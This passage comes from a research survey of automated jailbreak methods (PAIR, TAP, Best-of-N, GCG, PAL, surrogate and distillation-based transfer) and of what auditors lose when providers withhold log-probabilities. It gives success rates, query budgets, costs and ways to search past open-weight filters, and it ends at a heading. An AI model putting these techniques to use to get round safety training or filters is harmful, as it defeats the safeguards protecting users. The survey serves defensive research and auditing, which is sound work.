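| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 121 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 56.0 | about 2,200 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | about 2,900 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – | – |

When failed attacks are included, Claude Instant took about 24 times as many queries per success as GPT-4. Its reported average was lower than GPT-4's, but that average leaves out the failures, so it can be low because the few successes came early.

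The researchers chose Llama Guard as the judge because it rarely mistook a harmless reply for a jailbreak. In their test against human labels, it flagged 7% of harmless replies as jailbreaks but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. The true success rates may therefore be higher than the table shows. The misses also increase the number of queries the attacker uses, because the search continues after a success the judge missed.

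*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis et al., 2023) extended PAIR with a method called TAP. At each step, the attacker model writes several variations of a prompt instead of one. An evaluator model discards those that seem unlikely to work before they reach the target, then scores the target's replies to the rest. The highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round. TAP succeeded on 90% of requests to GPT-4 with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 37.7 queries for the best earlier method. On GPT-4o, it raised the success rate from 78% to 94% with 60% fewer queries.

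The researchers tested the method with each part removed in turn. Without branching, the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without pruning, the success rate stayed within 12 percentage points of the full method's, but the attack needed nearly twice as many queries. Pruning reduces the number of calls to the target by having the attacker's own models do more work, much as Hayase and colleagues did with Mistral.

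The 84% success rate on GPT-4 Turbo is below the 96% that Andriushchenko and colleagues reached with log-probabilities, though their search could run for up to 10,000 iterations per request. The gap between the rates is uncertain because the two papers judged success differently, but the difference in the number of queries is too large to be explained by how they judged it.

A broader comparison, *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), tested 17 methods, including PAIR and TAP, on eight older models with 160 questions. A random-search method with the same design as the 2024 attack had the highest average success rate, 85%. Part of its advantage may come from its prompt template, since PAIR and TAP start without one.

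### Asking many times

Repeated sampling needs no guidance. The attacker sends many versions of a request and stops when one works. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made small random changes to the characters in 159 requests and tested up to 10,000 versions of each. Unlike random search, the method doesn't build on earlier attempts, so the attacker can send all the versions at once. The researchers checked apparent successes by hand and counted a reply as a success if it contained relevant harmful information, even if the answer was incomplete.

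With 10,000 altered versions of each request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o, 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% to Gemini 1.5 Pro. A single unaltered request worked 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. With only 100 versions, the attack succeeded on 41% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% to GPT-4o, where the run cost $9.

The random changes matter because they make the model's replies more varied. With 500 attempts on GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 56% of requests, 22 times the rate for sending the unaltered request 500 times. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) adds that a Best-of-N figure is meaningful only if the attempts differ. At temperature zero, sending the same prompt 10,000 times may add little to sending it once.

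Best-of-N can also find a prompt that works only by luck. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts again, they got a harmful reply about 20% of the time. That is enough for an attacker who needs only one answer. But a developer can't assume that a prompt is safe because it failed once, or that a fix works because a known jailbreak failed the first time it was tried afterward.

If a request has a probability $\theta$ of succeeding on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

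$$1 - (1-\theta)^N$$

The success rate over a test set is the average of this value across requests, and $\theta$ differs greatly between them. Suppose half the requests succeed on 1% of attempts and the other half on 0.01%. After 100 attempts on each request, the attacker will have succeeded on about 63% of the first group and 1% of the second, or 32% overall. After 10,000 attempts, the figures will be nearly 100%, 63% and 82%. The overall rate keeps rising slowly because the easy requests succeed within relatively few attempts, while the hard ones take most of the queries.

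Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate roughly followed a power law:

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

Here ASR is the attack success rate, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. A fit to text results from 1,000 attempts predicted the rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) instead treats $\theta$ as an unknown probability that varies between requests, and models its distribution. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the success rate follows a clean power law and attributes an apparent speed-up at large $N$ to the limited size of the test sets. A forecast far beyond the tested number of attempts is therefore less certain than a good fit suggests.

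Repeated sampling also gives an unreliable judge more chances to make a mistake. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent each of 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama-2-7B 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. A test that only looked for refusal phrases found that the model complied at least once with every request. A stricter model judge found that it did so with 50% of them. The researchers had not validated that judge for this task, and some of the replies were incoherent or off topic. Even so, the stricter figure suggests that a model that refuses almost every request on the first try may answer many of them if they are sent repeatedly.

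The choice of judge affects PAIR just as much. Nguyen and colleagues ran a smaller version of PAIR on Vicuna-7B, and its success rate was 96% when judged by refusal phrases, 44% by a trained classifier and 34% by the stricter judge. When they changed the number of attempts allowed for two other attacks, and the way one of them searched, the attack that had been 32 percentage points ahead ended up 50 behind.

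### Fewer queries in 2026

Recent work aims for the same results with far fewer calls. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) reports a text-only attack that needs 7.9 queries per success on average, compared with 9.5 and 11.7 for two earlier methods that spread an attack over several messages. PAIR's averages are also per success, but they aren't directly comparable because they count only calls to the target, while these include some calls to the attacker's own models.

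A fixed budget for every request avoids that problem. Tan and colleagues allowed 10 queries to the target and compared PAIR and TAP with a new method that gets more information from each reply. Their judge is Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a set of fixed options instead of writing text. It estimates the probability that the reply attempts to answer the request, $P_{\text{engage}}$, and rates how specific the answer is from 0 to 1, $S$. The method multiplies the two:

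$$m = P_{\text{engage}} \cdot S$$

The attacker now has a continuous score again, even though the target returned only text. If the score rises and the target is engaging with the request, the attacker model pushes for more detail or completeness, whichever the reply lacks more. If the score stalls, it tries another approach or returns to the best attempt so far. The score can't fully replace log-probabilities, because two identical refusals get the same score however close each prompt came to working.

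The closed models tested were all recent except GPT-4.1 mini. The table gives each method's success rate on 100 AdvBench requests, as scored by a judge that none of the attacks had used during the search.

| Target model | PAIR | TAP | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22% | 62% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 15% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39% | 67% | 78% |

The new method beat TAP by only four requests on each of the first two models, so the gain from finer feedback on those models may be partly chance. Success rates differed much more between target models. With forty queries instead of five, the new method's success rate on Claude Haiku 5.5 rose from 14% to 31%. All three target models are small and inexpensive, and the researchers did not test larger flagship models.

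The researchers also tested filters on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B. Screening replies with Llama Guard cut the new method's success rate from 86% to 28%, and screening them with Jev cut it to 1%. The drop to 1% is less surprising because Jev blocks replies with a high $m$, the score that the attack tries to raise. But Jev also cut the success rates of PAIR and TAP, which don't use that score, to 3% and 4%. The filters were applied after each attack had chosen its final prompt, so the attacks could not adapt to them.

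*Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found that PAIR succeeded more often than TAP, the reverse of Tan and colleagues' ranking. With 25 queries per request, PAIR succeeded on 61.5% of requests to GPT-4o and TAP on 52.0%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 28.0% and 24.5%. The two papers used different test sets, judges and attacker models. The attacker model may matter most, because when Tan and colleagues used a weaker one against Qwen2.5-7B, TAP's success rate fell from 76% to 32%, while PAIR's fell only from 57% to 37%.

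Chen and colleagues' method did much better than either, with 84.0% on GPT-4o and 80.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the same 25 queries. It still needs only text from the target, but the attacker also runs an open-weight model locally and examines its internal states to find the words most likely to cause a refusal. The attacker then uses the limited queries to try rewording those parts of the prompt.

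## Open-weight models as stand-ins for a closed target

An attacker can use a downloaded open-weight model as a surrogate for a closed target and do most of the search for a jailbreak before contacting the target. On their own hardware, they can see every logit, compute exact gradients and run as many attempts as they like, and no provider can close their account. In a transfer attack, they finish the jailbreak on the surrogate and then try it on the target. They can also keep querying the target and use the surrogate only to choose which candidates to send.

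Searching locally is fast. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran 4,000 iterations of random search on Llama-3-8B in 20.9 minutes on one Nvidia A100, a data-center GPU. At that rate, the 10,000 iterations they allowed would take about 52 minutes. Most requests needed fewer than 200 iterations because the researchers started from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request. Reusing suffixes also raised the success rate on Llama-2-7B from 50% to 100%. The suffixes worked to some extent on larger versions of the same model, but the researchers repeated the process for each size to get the best results.

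### Gradient-guided search

Zou and colleagues introduced GCG, the gradient attack mentioned earlier, in 2023. It replaces one token of a suffix at a time. With a suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 640,000 possible replacements, too many to measure at every step. A single backward pass through the model estimates the effect of all of them. Write $g_{i,v}$ for the rate at which the loss would change if a little of token $v$ were mixed into position $i$. Replacing token $u$ with token $v$ at that position then changes the loss by roughly

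$$\Delta L \approx g_{i,v} - g_{i,u}$$

GCG uses this rough estimate only to shortlist 256 tokens for each position, 5,120 in all. It picks 512 of these at random, measures the loss for each and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

Over 500 steps, this adds up to 256,000 measurements for one request. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that that many queries would have cost $18 on GPT-3.5 Turbo, even if its API had returned the loss and gradients. In their experiments, attacking one request took two to four hours on an A100.

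Much of the benefit of having the weights comes from these measurements. Sitawarin and colleagues tested an improved version of GCG on Llama-2-7B. After 1,000 steps, it made the model write the exact target opening for 94% of requests when it used gradients and 78% when it used random replacements instead. The original GCG, which uses gradients, reached 56%.

An attacker planning a transfer can look for one suffix that works on many requests and on several surrogates:

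$$\min_s \sum_m \sum_x L_m(x, s)$$

Here $L_m(x, s)$ is the loss on surrogate $m$ for request $x$ with suffix $s$. Such a suffix is meant to exploit a weakness that the target shares. Optimizing over several requests together can also make the search more effective. Sitawarin and colleagues note that it raised GCG's reported success rate on Llama-2-7B from 56% to 88%.

GCG can't run directly on a closed model, so its published success rates on closed models come from transfer. Early results varied widely between providers. Andriushchenko and colleagues list other groups' success rates of 86% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 4% on Claude 2.0 and 0% on the first Claude Instant.

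### Using a surrogate to save queries

In PAL, Sitawarin and colleagues combined a surrogate, Vicuna-7B, with log-probabilities from the target. They started from a suffix optimized on Vicuna. At each step, PAL uses Vicuna's gradients to propose 128 candidates, scores them all on Vicuna and sends the best 32 to the target. The target's log-probabilities then determine which candidate goes on to the next step.

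The researchers tested PAL on 50 AdvBench requests with up to 25,000 queries each, and two of the researchers labeled every reply by hand. For Llama-2-7B, they simulated the OpenAI API of the time, including its limit of five log-probabilities. They compared PAL with TAP, the text-only attack described earlier, and with a random search without a surrogate. They also tried fine-tuning the surrogate on the target's replies during the attack.

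| Target model | TAP | Random search | PAL | PAL, surrogate fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 26% | 48% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 80% | Not tested | 78% | 84% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | 58% | Not tested | 70% | 74% |

On Llama-2-7B, the surrogate raised successful requests from 13 to 24 out of 50. It also raised the estimated cost per success from $0.60 to $1.54, partly because the attacker has to run a second model. The researchers did not test random search on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the results don't show how much the surrogate helped against a commercial model. On the June version, PAL without fine-tuning did no better than TAP, but it cost $0.24 per success compared with TAP's $1.34.

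PAL needs an API that offers log-probabilities or a logit bias. Andriushchenko and colleagues say that OpenAI's change to logit bias made the published version of PAL ineffective. An attacker can still use a surrogate model to make fewer queries when the target returns only text, as in Chen and colleagues' 2026 attack.

### From GPT-4 Turbo to Claude

A closed model can also serve as the surrogate. Andriushchenko and colleagues used OpenAI's log-probabilities to optimize suffixes on GPT-4 Turbo, then tried them on Anthropic's Claude models. They sent each prompt up to 100 times at a temperature of 1. A separate test appears to have used the same handwritten prompt without the suffix, which gives a rough idea of how much the suffix contributed. The table shows results with the handwritten instructions in the system prompt.

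| Target model | No suffix, one try | With suffix, one try | With suffix, up to 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 70% | 40% | 54% |
| Claude 2.0 | 92% | 90% | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 68% | 98% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 70% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 96% | 96% |

The suffix accounted for nearly all of the success on Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, and it doubled the success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The handwritten prompt was enough on Claude 2.0, and the suffix made the attack less effective on Claude Instant. Every attempt failed on Claude 3 Opus, even though two of the models on which the transfer worked best are from the same generation.

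One provider's log-probabilities can therefore help an attacker against another provider's model. Anthropic returned no log-probabilities, but suffixes optimized with OpenAI's still worked against three Anthropic models. The researchers report no comparable test of suffixes from an open-weight model, so it isn't clear whether the attack would have worked as well if OpenAI had also withheld its log-probabilities.

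### When transfer fails

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal states of four small open-weight models to find out why some suffixes transfer and others don't. It uses the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average internal state after harmful requests and after harmless ones. Earlier research had found that adding this direction to a model's state makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model answer harmful ones.

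Write $v$ for the refusal direction, $a(x)$ for the model's internal state after request $x$, and $a(x,s)$ for its state after the same request with suffix $s$. The researchers define the suffix's push as

$$\text{push} = a(x) \cdot v - a(x,s) \cdot v$$

A large push moves the model away from refusal. Suppose two requests score 8 and 5 along the refusal direction, and a suffix with a push of 4 lowers both scores. The first falls to 4 and the second to 1, so the second request is more likely to get an answer.

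Ball and colleagues generated 10,000 suffixes on each model. Suffixes with a large push transferred to other requests more often, and requests with low initial scores were easier to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success.

Most of that analysis concerns transfer between requests on the same model. The researchers also tested transfer between models and found that suffixes from Llama 3.2, which was harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's did on Llama. A surrogate with strong safety training may therefore be more useful to an attacker than one that is easy to jailbreak, although the comparison covered only two small models.

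A transfer can also fail because of the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. A suffix optimized as one sequence of tokens reaches the target as text, and the target may split that text differently. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) had to discard any candidate whose tokens changed when they converted it to text and back, even when they attacked the same model they had used for optimization.

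Hofer and colleagues report some of the most recent figures on transfer to closed models, though they test prompt injection instead of jailbreaks. They optimized GCG strings on Qwen3-4B and replayed them on other models. An attack counted as successful only if the AI agent carried out the hidden instruction.

| Target model | Success rate of strings from Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 25–36% |
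| Gemini 2.5 Flash | At most 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% |

The strings worked on a much larger model from the same family but rarely on other developers' models. Even on Qwen3-4B itself, GCG succeeded in only 24.1% of cases. An adapted version of TAP succeeded in 45.2% of cases on Qwen3-4B and about 5% when it attacked GPT-5 directly. The researchers conclude that needing access to the target is still a meaningful barrier for attackers. They did not try a large open-weight model as the surrogate, so the barrier may be lower for an attacker who can run one.

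Attacks written in ordinary language may transfer better, because they don't depend on a particular sequence of unusual tokens. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) describes replaying the 40 most successful simulated conversations found on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, against closed models. The attacks were less successful on Claude than on models from OpenAI and Google.

### Shared data and distillation

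Sitawarin and colleagues expected surrogates to remain useful because many language models share an architecture, a base model or training data drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers also distill open-weight models from closed ones, sometimes using conversations that users have published, which gives an attacker a ready-made imitation of the target.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether greater similarity leads to better transfer. They sent 10,329 jailbreak prompts to 20 open-weight models and had a judge model score ten replies to each prompt. They also measured how alike each pair of models was, without using any harmful requests. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts that a model represented most similarly. If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the resulting sets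 of pairs for two models, their similarity is

$$\frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

For highly similar models, a prompt's average score on one was always a good guide to whether it would work on the other. For less similar models, this held for some pairs but not others. The measure shows how well one model can rank prompts for use on another, regardless of how many succeed, so a surrogate can be a good guide even to a target that resists most attacks.

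The researchers then trained one model to imitate another, using the second model's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in the first model's own refusals so that it would keep its safety training. When Qwen2.5-14B imitated Gemma-2-27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. On average, the two models agreed on about 44 of the 100 nearest prompts before the training and about 59 afterward.

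Transfer improved in all three pairs the researchers tested. After training, the prompts that worked best on the imitating model were more likely to work on the original. Part of this improvement may come from better selection, because training also changed which prompts worked on the imitator. But suffixes optimized with GCG on the trained imitator also transferred better than suffixes optimized on the same model before training, so training made the imitator more useful for creating attacks too.

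An attacker could do this with text-only access. Angell and colleagues sent no harmful requests to the model they were imitating, so a provider looking for refused requests would see nothing unusual, though it might notice that one customer had sent 52,000 instructions.

That experiment included no closed models, and the evidence from PAL is mixed. Fine-tuning PAL's surrogate on the target's replies raised the number of successful requests, out of 50, by three on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and by two on the other, but lowered it by three on Llama-2-7B. Distillation may also have little effect on models that are already related, since Angell and colleagues found that it hardly changed the similarity of two models from the same family.

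Angell and colleagues cite *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) among earlier work showing that attacks transfer inconsistently, especially to models with extensive safety training. Angell and colleagues' results make transfer more predictable between open models, where anyone can measure how similar the internal states are. An attacker can't measure a closed model's internal states, so they would have to guess which surrogate is closest or test several against the target.

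### How far open-weight models lag behind

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reported that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's combined index of model capabilities, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to *Open-weight models*, a collection of Epoch AI's findings, the lag was about three months in October 2025. For cyber capabilities alone, Epoch AI estimated the lag at six to seven months in October 2026.

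*How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public and private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that some tests may exaggerate the gap, because companies that host open-weight models may serve degraded versions.

An open-weight model that lags only slightly in capability may not respond to jailbreaks like a closed one, but more importantly, an attacker may be able to use it instead of the closed model. Someone with a model's weights can remove much of its refusal training. Angell and colleagues deleted the refusal direction from a model and collected its answers to harmful requests as a step in making their suffixes. Transfer attacks are therefore worth the effort mainly for requests that the best available open-weight model can't answer well.

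### Hosted open-weight models

Epoch AI's list of tested models includes Kimi K2.5 hosted by Fireworks and GLM-4.7 hosted by Together, and anyone can download both models. An attacker can therefore use the target model itself as the surrogate, run the whole search locally, and send only the finished prompt to the host.

Withholding log-probabilities for a hosted open-weight model does little except inconvenience attackers who can't run the model themselves. The largest models need several expensive GPUs, but an attacker could rent them or use another host that returns log-probabilities. If the target host runs a compressed copy of the model, its log-probabilities will differ slightly from those of the attacker's copy, and an adversarial suffix that only just works on the attacker's copy may fail on the host's.

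The host's log-probabilities reveal more if the host has privately changed the model. *Snare* (2026) reports that suffixes barely transfer, in either direction, between original models and copies adapted with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added parameters. But the adaptation was a defense designed to disrupt suffix searches, so the result doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning has the same effect. Fine-tuning for another purpose can weaken a model's refusals, so Angell and colleagues included refusals in their training data.

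The hosted model may also differ from the downloaded one by having a private system prompt, which can have a large effect. When Andriushchenko and colleagues moved their handwritten instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, the success of the transferred attack on Claude 2.0 rose from 48% to 100%. They controlled the system prompt in that test, whereas a host's customer usually has to guess it or try to reconstruct it. With log-probabilities from the host, the attacker could optimize against the model and its system prompt together without knowing the prompt's text.

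The attacker may also have to get past filters that are separate from the model. If the host uses an open-weight filter such as Llama Guard without changing it, the attacker can download that too and search for a prompt that gets past both the model and the filter.

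## What developers and auditors lose without log-probabilities

Attackers can often do without a target model's log-probabilities by reading its text output or searching on a surrogate model. Developers and auditors also have substitutes, but some are thousands of times less efficient, and a few tasks have no workable substitute.

### Confidence scores and ratings

The most common use of log-probabilities is to measure confidence, for example to decide which of a classifier's answers a person should check. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, use the same idea to decide when a fact-checking system should search for evidence. They add up the probabilities of the tokens that mean "true", do the same for "false", and take the difference as the model's certainty:

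$$\tau = |p_{\text{true}} - p_{\text{false}}|$$

If the totals are 70% and 20%, the certainty is 0.5. As an exception, the researchers set the certainty to 1 when the two most likely tokens give the same verdict, which can overstate it. If "True" has a probability of 40%, "true" 25% and "False" 24%, the difference between the totals is 0.41, but the certainty is set to 1.

A developer with text-only access can ask the model how confident it is, but models tend to overstate their confidence. On a set of scientific claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence had a calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 23.5 points. A score that uses log-probabilities reduced the error to 12.9 points, but log-probabilities account for only part of the improvement. The score also measures whether the model's explanations contradict each other when it has to assume first that a claim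 is true and then that it is false. A developer can test for such contradictions with text alone.

Log-probabilities also show how unlikely a text is under a model. A token's surprisal is its negative log-probability, so an unlikely token has high surprisal. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) applies this measure to rating scales. The prompt ends just before the rating, and the researcher reads the surprisal of every possible rating instead of letting the model write one.

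| Rating | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3.00 |
| 2 | 10% | 2.30 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.51 |
| 4 | 20% | 1.61 |
| 5 | 5% | 3.00 |

At temperature zero, a text-only user would see "3" whether the model gave that rating the probability in the table or 98%. Entropy, the probability-weighted average of surprisal, is 1.16 in the first case and 0.13 in the second, if the other four ratings share the remaining 2% equally. Katz found that entropy tended to distinguish ambiguous items from easy ones in tasks such as detecting figurative language. He also warns that a model may split its probability between spellings of the same answer, so a developer who reads only one spelling will underestimate that answer's probability.

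### Replacing one reading with many samples

When a text-only user estimates a probability by counting replies at a temperature of 1, the standard error depends on the true probability $p$ and the number of independent samples $n$:

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the standard error to be a tenth of $p$, the user needs $100(1-p)/p$ samples.

| Probability | Samples for a standard error of 10% of its value |
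|---|---|
| 50% | 100 |
| 10% | 900 |
| 1% | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 99,900 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 100 million |

About a third of such estimates would still be off by more than 10%. The user would need about 38,000 samples to estimate a probability of 1% to within 10% of its true value 95% of the time.

Chauvin and colleagues use a price of $12 per million output tokens for GPT-4.1. At that price, 9,900 one-token replies cost about 12 cents, which may be acceptable for one measurement. Repeating the measurement for each of 10,000 test items would cost about $1,200 in output tokens, compared with a total of 12 cents for one log-probability per item. Prompt tokens would add to both costs.

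Without log-probabilities, developers can still estimate the confidence of most classifiers precisely enough by sampling. If a model gives its label a probability of 90%, a hundred samples will estimate that probability with a standard error of 3 percentage points, which is enough to decide whether a person should check the answer. Auditors lose much more when they want to measure something rare, such as a harmful reply that a model gives once in a million requests.

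Reported log-probabilities also contain noise. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the same one-letter prompt for two weeks and saw the values fluctuate, probably because a provider processes requests in batches of different sizes and on different hardware. The noise is usually small. Hayase and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.068 on an older model, which corresponds to an error of about 7% in the probability. An auditor without log-probabilities would need about 21,000 samples to estimate a probability of 1% with the same precision.

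A provider can also round log-probabilities, add noise to them, or leave out the effect of a setting, as OpenAI does with logit bias. Samples show what users receive, including the effects of hidden reasoning and filters, so an auditor can use log-probabilities to find cases worth testing and then sample those cases to confirm the result.

### Memorized text and stolen models

Models sometimes reproduce private or copyrighted text from their training data. Liu and colleagues measure this risk by how many queries an attacker would need to obtain a given passage. They run the passage through the model and note how highly it ranks the correct next token at each position. If the correct token ranks fourth, an attacker who can limit the model to its top four tokens and raise the temperature until they are about equally likely will get the right one a quarter of the time. With $r_t$ for the rank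 at position $t$, the chance of obtaining a passage of $l$ tokens in one attempt is at most

$$p = \prod_{t=1}^{l} \frac{1}{r_t}$$

For four tokens ranked 1, 1, 2 and 4, that chance is one in eight. The researchers express the risk as $b = -\log_2 p$, so here $b$ is 3 and the attacker would need about $2^3 = 8$ attempts. This is a worst case, because a real attacker doesn't know the ranks in advance.

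One pass over a document gives all the ranks. Checking every 50-token extract of a 1,000-token document by generating it would take 47,550 passes. Sampling is even less practical for passages that are hard to extract. When $b$ is 32, an auditor would need an average of 4.3 billion attempts to get one success.

The method also finds risks that membership inference, another common audit, can miss. Membership inference tests whether someone can tell that a passage was in the training data. Liu and colleagues show that a model can do well on that test and still reproduce protected text, for example because the passage was already easy to predict.

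They also recommend limiting how many top-token probabilities an API returns. In an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, 20% of the passages tested had a $b$ of at most 32. Further training reduced the share to 0.4%, and adding API limits reduced it to 0.03%. With such a limit, the developer can still measure the risk internally, but an outside auditor can't see the ranks of tokens below the cutoff. The auditor also needs to score text that the model didn't choose, which OpenAI made harder when it stopped users from combining log-probabilities with echo.

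The watermark that Lu and colleagues designed to identify stolen models poses a different problem, because the suspect controls the API. The owner trains the model so that its internal states lean towards a secret pattern at influential points in its reasoning, such as the digits in a math problem. The owner then sends ordinary questions to a suspect service and looks for traces of the pattern in the top-k log-probabilities. Fine-tuning or compressing the stolen model may shift all the values, so the check estimates the shift from a set of reference tokens and subtracts it.

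A thief can defeat this check by returning only text. Owners can verify some older watermarks from text alone by sending a secret trigger that produces a particular reply. Lu and colleagues argue that training a model to respond to fixed triggers can harm its performance on complex tasks, and that a thief may detect the triggers and filter them out.

### Detecting unannounced changes

A company that tests a hosted model before using it usually assumes the provider will keep serving the same one. The provider may instead compress the model to save money, retrain it against new jailbreaks or change its system prompt. In 2025, modified system prompts reached users of xAI's Grok on the social network X three times. xAI blamed two of the changes on rogue employees and the third on a faulty update.

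The one-letter test that Chauvin and colleagues described in December 2025 is a cheap way to notice such changes. Their program collects two sets of top-k readings for the first output token, one from each period or service it compares, and averages each token's log-probability within each set. With $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ for the two averages of token $i$, and $m$ for the number of tokens seen, the difference is

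$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |\bar a_i - \bar b_i|$$

If a token is missing from one reading's list, the program uses the lowest value on that list, since the true value can't be higher. It then repeatedly shuffles all the readings into two random sets. If few of these random pairs of sets differ as much as the real pair, noise is unlikely to explain the difference, and the model has probably changed.

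The researchers tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They compared it with two text-only tests. One compares accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, and the other compares 50-token replies to 25 prompts. The detection score in the table is the chance that a test finds a bigger difference for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5.

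| Test | Detection score | Cost of a year's hourly monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of replies | 0.670 | $146 |

The log-probability test's lead over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, since their 95% confidence intervals overlap. Its advantages in cost and in detecting small changes are clearer. It reliably detected a single step of fine-tuning on one example and the removal of one in 1,024 of a model's weights, the smallest share the researchers tried. The algebra test was as reliable only when they had removed one in 16 weights, and the comparison of replies only when they had removed half.

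All three tests had trouble detecting LoRA updates, which train only a few added parameters. On one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 1/3,000 as much as an ordinary step, and 256 LoRA steps changed them about as much as one ordinary step. A provider's small LoRA update could therefore go undetected.

The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the 189 live endpoints they monitored. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability because the published weights don't change. They detected a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure but none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints they tracked.

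Nobody has confirmed the changes. Lambda and Nebius told the researchers that they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. To avoid false alarms, the researchers counted a change only if $S$ was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and exceeded 1, which means that the tokens' probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. These rules would miss many of the small changes that the method detected in the laboratory, so 37 is probably an undercount.

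The test does not identify what changed, so it is mainly useful for deciding when a more expensive investigation is worthwhile. A provider could also evade it by recognizing the one-letter prompt and returning stored values, and the auditor would then have to pay for longer and more varied prompts.

### Refusal signals below the cutoff

Some safety research needs more log-probabilities than any major API returns. In May 2026, Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, described a way to see how a jailbreak succeeds as well as whether it does. They made lists of words and phrases associated with refusing and complying, which correspond to 51 and 52 tokens on Llama-3.1-8B. After each token of a reply, they average the ten highest logits on each list and subtract one average from the other:

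$$S_t = \mu_{\text{comply}}(t) - \mu_{\text{refuse}}(t)$$

A negative margin means that refusal is ahead. In one example on Mistral, the margin turned negative at the fifth token during a failed jailbreak. When a different attack succeeded on the same request, the margin did not turn negative until the 42nd token, which was too late to prevent a harmful answer. An attack success rate records only the outcome, but a developer who wants to fix the weakness needs to know whether the refusal came late or never came.

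The researchers tested three attacks on four open-weight models. They also stopped any reply whose margin had not turned negative within five tokens, which cut the overall attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%. This rule stopped no replies to ordinary harmless requests, but it stopped 46% of replies to harmless requests that used the same format as an attack. The margin is therefore more useful for diagnosis than as a filter.

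To test whether someone could compute the margin through an ordinary API, the researchers hid all but the top tokens on Llama-3.1-8B. With the top 20, an average of only 2.0% to 3.2% of the 51 refusal tokens were visible, depending on the attack, or one or two at each position. The resulting margin had almost no correlation with the true one and matched it on whether refusal or compliance was ahead only 52% to 58% of the time. Even the top 200 tokens gave a poor estimate, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.47.

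Low visibility is not surprising, because few refusal words make sense in the middle of a sentence. But it means a cutoff of 20 can obstruct this diagnostic more than it obstructs a jailbreak search. The attacker needs one compliant token at the start of the reply and can choose one already on the list, while the auditor needs dozens of particular tokens at every position. A provider that returns 20 log-probabilities to everyone may therefore give attackers what they need without giving these researchers enough. However, the experiment covers one small model and one diagnostic, and confidence scores work well with far fewer tokens.

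### Access for auditors and vetted researchers

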